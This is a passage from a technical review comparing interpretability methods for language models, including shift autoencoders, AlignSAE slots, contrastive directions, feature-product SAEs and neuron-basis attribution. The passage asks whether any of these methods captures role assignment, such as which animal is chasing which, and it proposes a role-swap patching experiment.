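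Mueller, Lee and colleagues, including Joshi, ran a broader comparison in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025). They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how strongly the concepts were correlated. Shift autoencoders and TopK SAEs identified the concepts best among the unsupervised methods, and only the shift autoencoders were unaffected by correlation up to 1. Probes did better than either until the correlation exceeded 0.9. The shift autoencoders beat a public SAE on Pythia but not on Gemma.

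Shift autoencoders did less well at steering. Mueller and colleagues divided each unit's effect on its own concept by its total effect on the other concepts. Shift autoencoders averaged 0.29 to 0.50 and TopK SAEs 0.45 to 0.84, with TopK ahead in all four settings. Both usually changed the other concepts more, in total, than the intended one. The comparison is not quite even, because the shift autoencoders used the final layer and the other methods used a middle one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the other methods did worse in pilot tests on the final layer.

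The choice of layer is also a problem for role assignment. By the final layer, the model may already have turned "the dogs are being chased" into "the next word is dogs", the same ambiguity that affects the indirect-object task. A shift autoencoder at an earlier layer would be more informative, though Joshi and colleagues consider their linearity assumption better justified at the last layer.

### Slots for named relations

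If the relations of interest are known, a researcher can assign each one a feature in advance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, train an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 and then continue training it with labels, reserving one unit, called a slot, for each relation. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_{\text{align}}L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\perp}L_{\perp} + \lambda_{\text{val}}L_{\text{val}}.$$

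- $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction and sparsity loss.
- $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the correct slot is the most active of the slots.
- $L_{\perp}$ penalises correlation between the slots and the remaining, unlabelled features.
- $L_{\text{val}}$ trains a small network to predict the answer from the slots, so that they contain information relevant to the answer.

The main task used 1,000 invented biographies and questions about six relations, such as birth date, employer and university. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on this material and then froze it. At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every relation on test questions, and in 91% of cases on questions with unfamiliar wording. An SAE without labels spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features.

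The slots also influenced the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues added the direction of the university slot to a question about someone's birth date, the model answered with that person's university, "Wesleyan University". Such swaps succeeded in 84.7% of trials at the best strength for that layer, although the abstract gives 94.8%. Removing either the alignment term or the correlation penalty reduced success to 5%, even though without the correlation penalty the correct slot was still the most active in 69% of cases with unfamiliar wording.

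The model's answers were much harder to control when questions combined two relations. For "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", the model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. The slots identified the relation perfectly at both steps, but swapping the relation changed the answer as intended in at most 7.9% of trials, compared with under 3% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that an edit at one token and one layer cannot redirect information that attention gathers from all earlier tokens.

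This method requires someone to list the relations and label examples of each before training, and a relation that is not on the list gets no slot. The list can be fairly long. With 91 relations, the correct slot was the most active on 76% of unfamiliar questions, compared with about 1% for guessing. But Yang and colleagues point out that the correspondence between slots and relations is partly a product of the labels. It may not reflect how the model itself organises the relations.

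AlignSAE's slots also represent relation types, so they do not solve the problem of role swaps. "Ann is Bob's boss" and "Bob is Ann's boss" would both belong to the "boss of" slot in its list for two-step questions. Separating them would require slots for people in roles, like the entries in the supervised dictionaries for the indirect-object task. The list also has a separate slot for "reports to", although "Bob reports to Ann" states the same fact as "Ann is Bob's boss".

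### One direction for the whole contrast

Using a difference of means, the raw contrastive direction introduced earlier for negation, takes less compute. Its dot product with the gradient estimates the effect of the whole contrast. The direction requires no dictionary and includes anything an SAE would have left in its reconstruction error.

Some evidence suggests that models are unusually sensitive to contrastive directions. Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B used about 30 matched prompts per side to contrast English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell, and male with female. The researchers rotated the final token's activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation moved near the end of the model. Contrastive directions produced a large response at much smaller angles than SAE decoder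 directions did. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones, whether the features were strongly active on the prompt, strongly active on the opposite side of the contrast, or chosen at random. The results were the same when the researchers measured the change in the model's predictions instead.

The comparison favours the contrastive direction, however, because it can combine many features while each SAE direction represents only one. Suppose a contrast is the sum of 20 perpendicular features with equal weight. Each feature then has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with the whole, so a change along one feature must be about 4.5 times as large to move the activation equally far along the contrast. A fairer test would combine all the SAE features that change between the contrasting inputs into one direction. If the model also responded weakly to that direction, the evidence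 against the SAE would be much stronger.

A single direction also doesn't separate the components of a contrast. The direction from English to Mandarin could combine script, vocabulary and the likely next word, and a high attribution score for the whole direction would not show which of these mattered. For role swaps, the differences also average out to zero if the pairs are randomly ordered. Always subtracting "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", in many contexts, would avoid this, but the resulting direction might work only for cats and dogs.

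Tensor products explain why, and offer a way to take the direction apart. If the model binds words to roles in this way, the difference between the two sentences is

$$E - E' = (v_{\text{cats}} - v_{\text{dogs}})\,(r_{\text{chaser}} - r_{\text{chased}})^{\top}.$$

The role part is the same for every pair of animals, but the word part changes. A researcher who has fitted the word and role vectors could therefore calculate the direction for a pair that never appeared together in the data.

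Zhang and McCoy tested this kind of prediction on sentences in which one word replaces another. In ModernBERT, one of their embedding models, the differences produced by the same replacement in different sentences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89. Differences calculated from the fitted word and role vectors matched the observed ones better, at 0.94. They also completed analogies between sentences at least as accurately as differences between the models' own activations. Zhang and McCoy did not test swapping the subject and object, and their method needs a fixed sentence structure with roles specified by hand.

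### Products of features

Another proposal keeps ordinary features but adds terms for how they combine. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) distinguishes feature identity (which concepts are present) from feature integration (how they combine). For instance, "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B together with a second component that takes the feature code and adds a correction to the reconstruction. Part of the correction is linear in the feature activations, and part depends on products of pairs of them.

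Joint training reduced reconstruction error by 41% compared with an ordinary SAE. It also reduced the distortion in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation, by 51.9%. Nearly all of this second improvement came from the linear part, which reduced the distortion by 50.9% without the products. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the linear part captures. The extra components made up about a third of the system's parameters, so the added capacity may account for part of the gain.

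Claflin tested the products by crossing formal and informal text with emotional and neutral text. A second SAE, trained on the component that computes the products, had a feature whose effect on the model's vocabulary depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). But the texts that activated such features most strongly were unhelpful, consisting mainly of words like "that" and closing brackets.

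Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use a simpler design that adds products of two and three features to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z\otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z\otimes z\otimes z).$$

One method aims to represent "Starbucks" as more than the sum of "star" and "coffee" without giving it a feature of its own. It adds terms that share a small set of directions, so they increased the parameter count by only 3% on GPT-2. Across four language models, probes trained on the feature codes improved by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error.

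Neither kind of product can separate two identical codes, because both take the code as input. The order of the features doesn't change the product either, since cats times dogs equals dogs times cats. Adding role features to the same token does not help. If features for cats, dogs, chaser and chased are all active at strength 1, then "cats times chaser" and "dogs times chaser" both equal 1, whichever animal is chasing. Training with products might still lead the encoder to put more relational information into the code, but only an experiment on role-swapped prompts would show whether it does.

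The products of features in PolySAE's decoder also complicate attribution, because a feature's contribution to the reconstruction depends on which other features are active. Its decoder column therefore no longer gives its full effect, and a researcher has to score the pairs separately or choose a rule for dividing each pair's credit between its two features.

### The model's own neurons

The last alternative is to do without a dictionary and attribute the output to the neurons inside the model's MLPs. If $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the vector that it writes to the residual stream, the difference between an MLP's outputs on two prompts is exactly

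$$\Delta y = \sum_k \Delta h_k\, w_k.$$

There is no reconstruction error, so the difference between the inputs can't be lost in it. This sum still omits information that attention passes along without the MLPs.

Neurons looked like a poor choice in the study of subject–verb agreement described at the start, which needed far more of them than SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) traces the gap to two choices in earlier work, one of which was to use the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, hidden neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

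Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies each difference in activation by the gradient of a simplified model. The simplified model holds attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity constant. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons selected with RelP reproduced nearly all of Llama's performance on agreement, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. This made neurons roughly as compact a basis as SAE features, without the need to train a dictionary.

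They also examined how the instruction-tuned model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

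Like attribution graphs with frozen attention, RelP doesn't explain where a head attends, which would still require query–key attribution. The inputs in each agreement pair also differ in a word, as in "The parent" and "The parents". A harder test would compare "the secretary near the cars" with "the secretaries near the car". Each phrase has one singular noun and one plural noun, so the model has to track which noun is singular and which is plural.

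Two publications from the AI company Goodfire in November 2026 make a broader case for neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, judging by the circuits they took part in. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be strongly active on a passage, and was 95% accurate when the passages to tell apart were strongly activating ones and random text.

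In the companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata challenges the main reason for using SAEs. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known neurons with several unrelated meanings. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. He adds that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single function.

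Negative activations could help distinguish relations. Unlike an SAE feature, one neuron could in principle represent "larger" with one sign and "smaller" with the other. A list of active neurons would then need to include the sign to show the difference.

In the main published objection, a LessWrong reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the results depend on which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post's proposed tests cover patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, as well as nonsense text, system prompts and jailbreaks. Another proposed test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

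These objections apply especially to role assignment. The activations of a neuron described as "active on text about animals chasing each other" would be easy to predict against random text, but the description omits which animal is chasing. Loss could also rise by 2.9% on average while rising far more on the few sentences where roles decide the next word. The weak activations may even encode the roles, since small differences in activation can matter.

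### Do any of these methods test role assignment?

No experiment in this section compares prompts that contain the same words with their roles swapped. The table lists the contrasts each experiment used.

| Method | What receives the credit | Contrasts tested | Compared with ordinary SAEs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Parts of a difference | Language, gender, voice, tense, sentiment | Better on correlated concepts, less selective steering than TopK | Paired activations, new training |
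| AlignSAE | Slots for named relations | 6 to 91 relation types | One slot in place of hundreds of features | Labels for every relation |
| Difference of means | One direction | Language, programming language, gender | Stronger response to small changes | About 30 prompts per side |
| Feature products | Features and their combinations | Formality and emotion | Lower error or better probes | Extra parameters, unclear meanings |
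| Neurons | Hidden units of MLPs | Singular and plural subjects | About equally compact | Hundreds of neurons to label |

Zhang and McCoy's work comes closest to recovering the relations that shared feature sets miss, because their probes identify the subject and object separately and their formula gives a definite prediction of what a swap should do.

A fairly simple experiment could compare these methods directly. A researcher could patch whole activations between role-swapped prompts, as in the previous section, using active and passive sentences about many pairs of animals. Restricting the patch to ten SAE features, ten shift units, ten neurons or one contrastive direction would show how much of the effect each method recovers. The test animals should not appear in the data used to build the directions or train the shift units. Otherwise, a direction that only separates cats from dogs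 could look like one that represents who is chasing.
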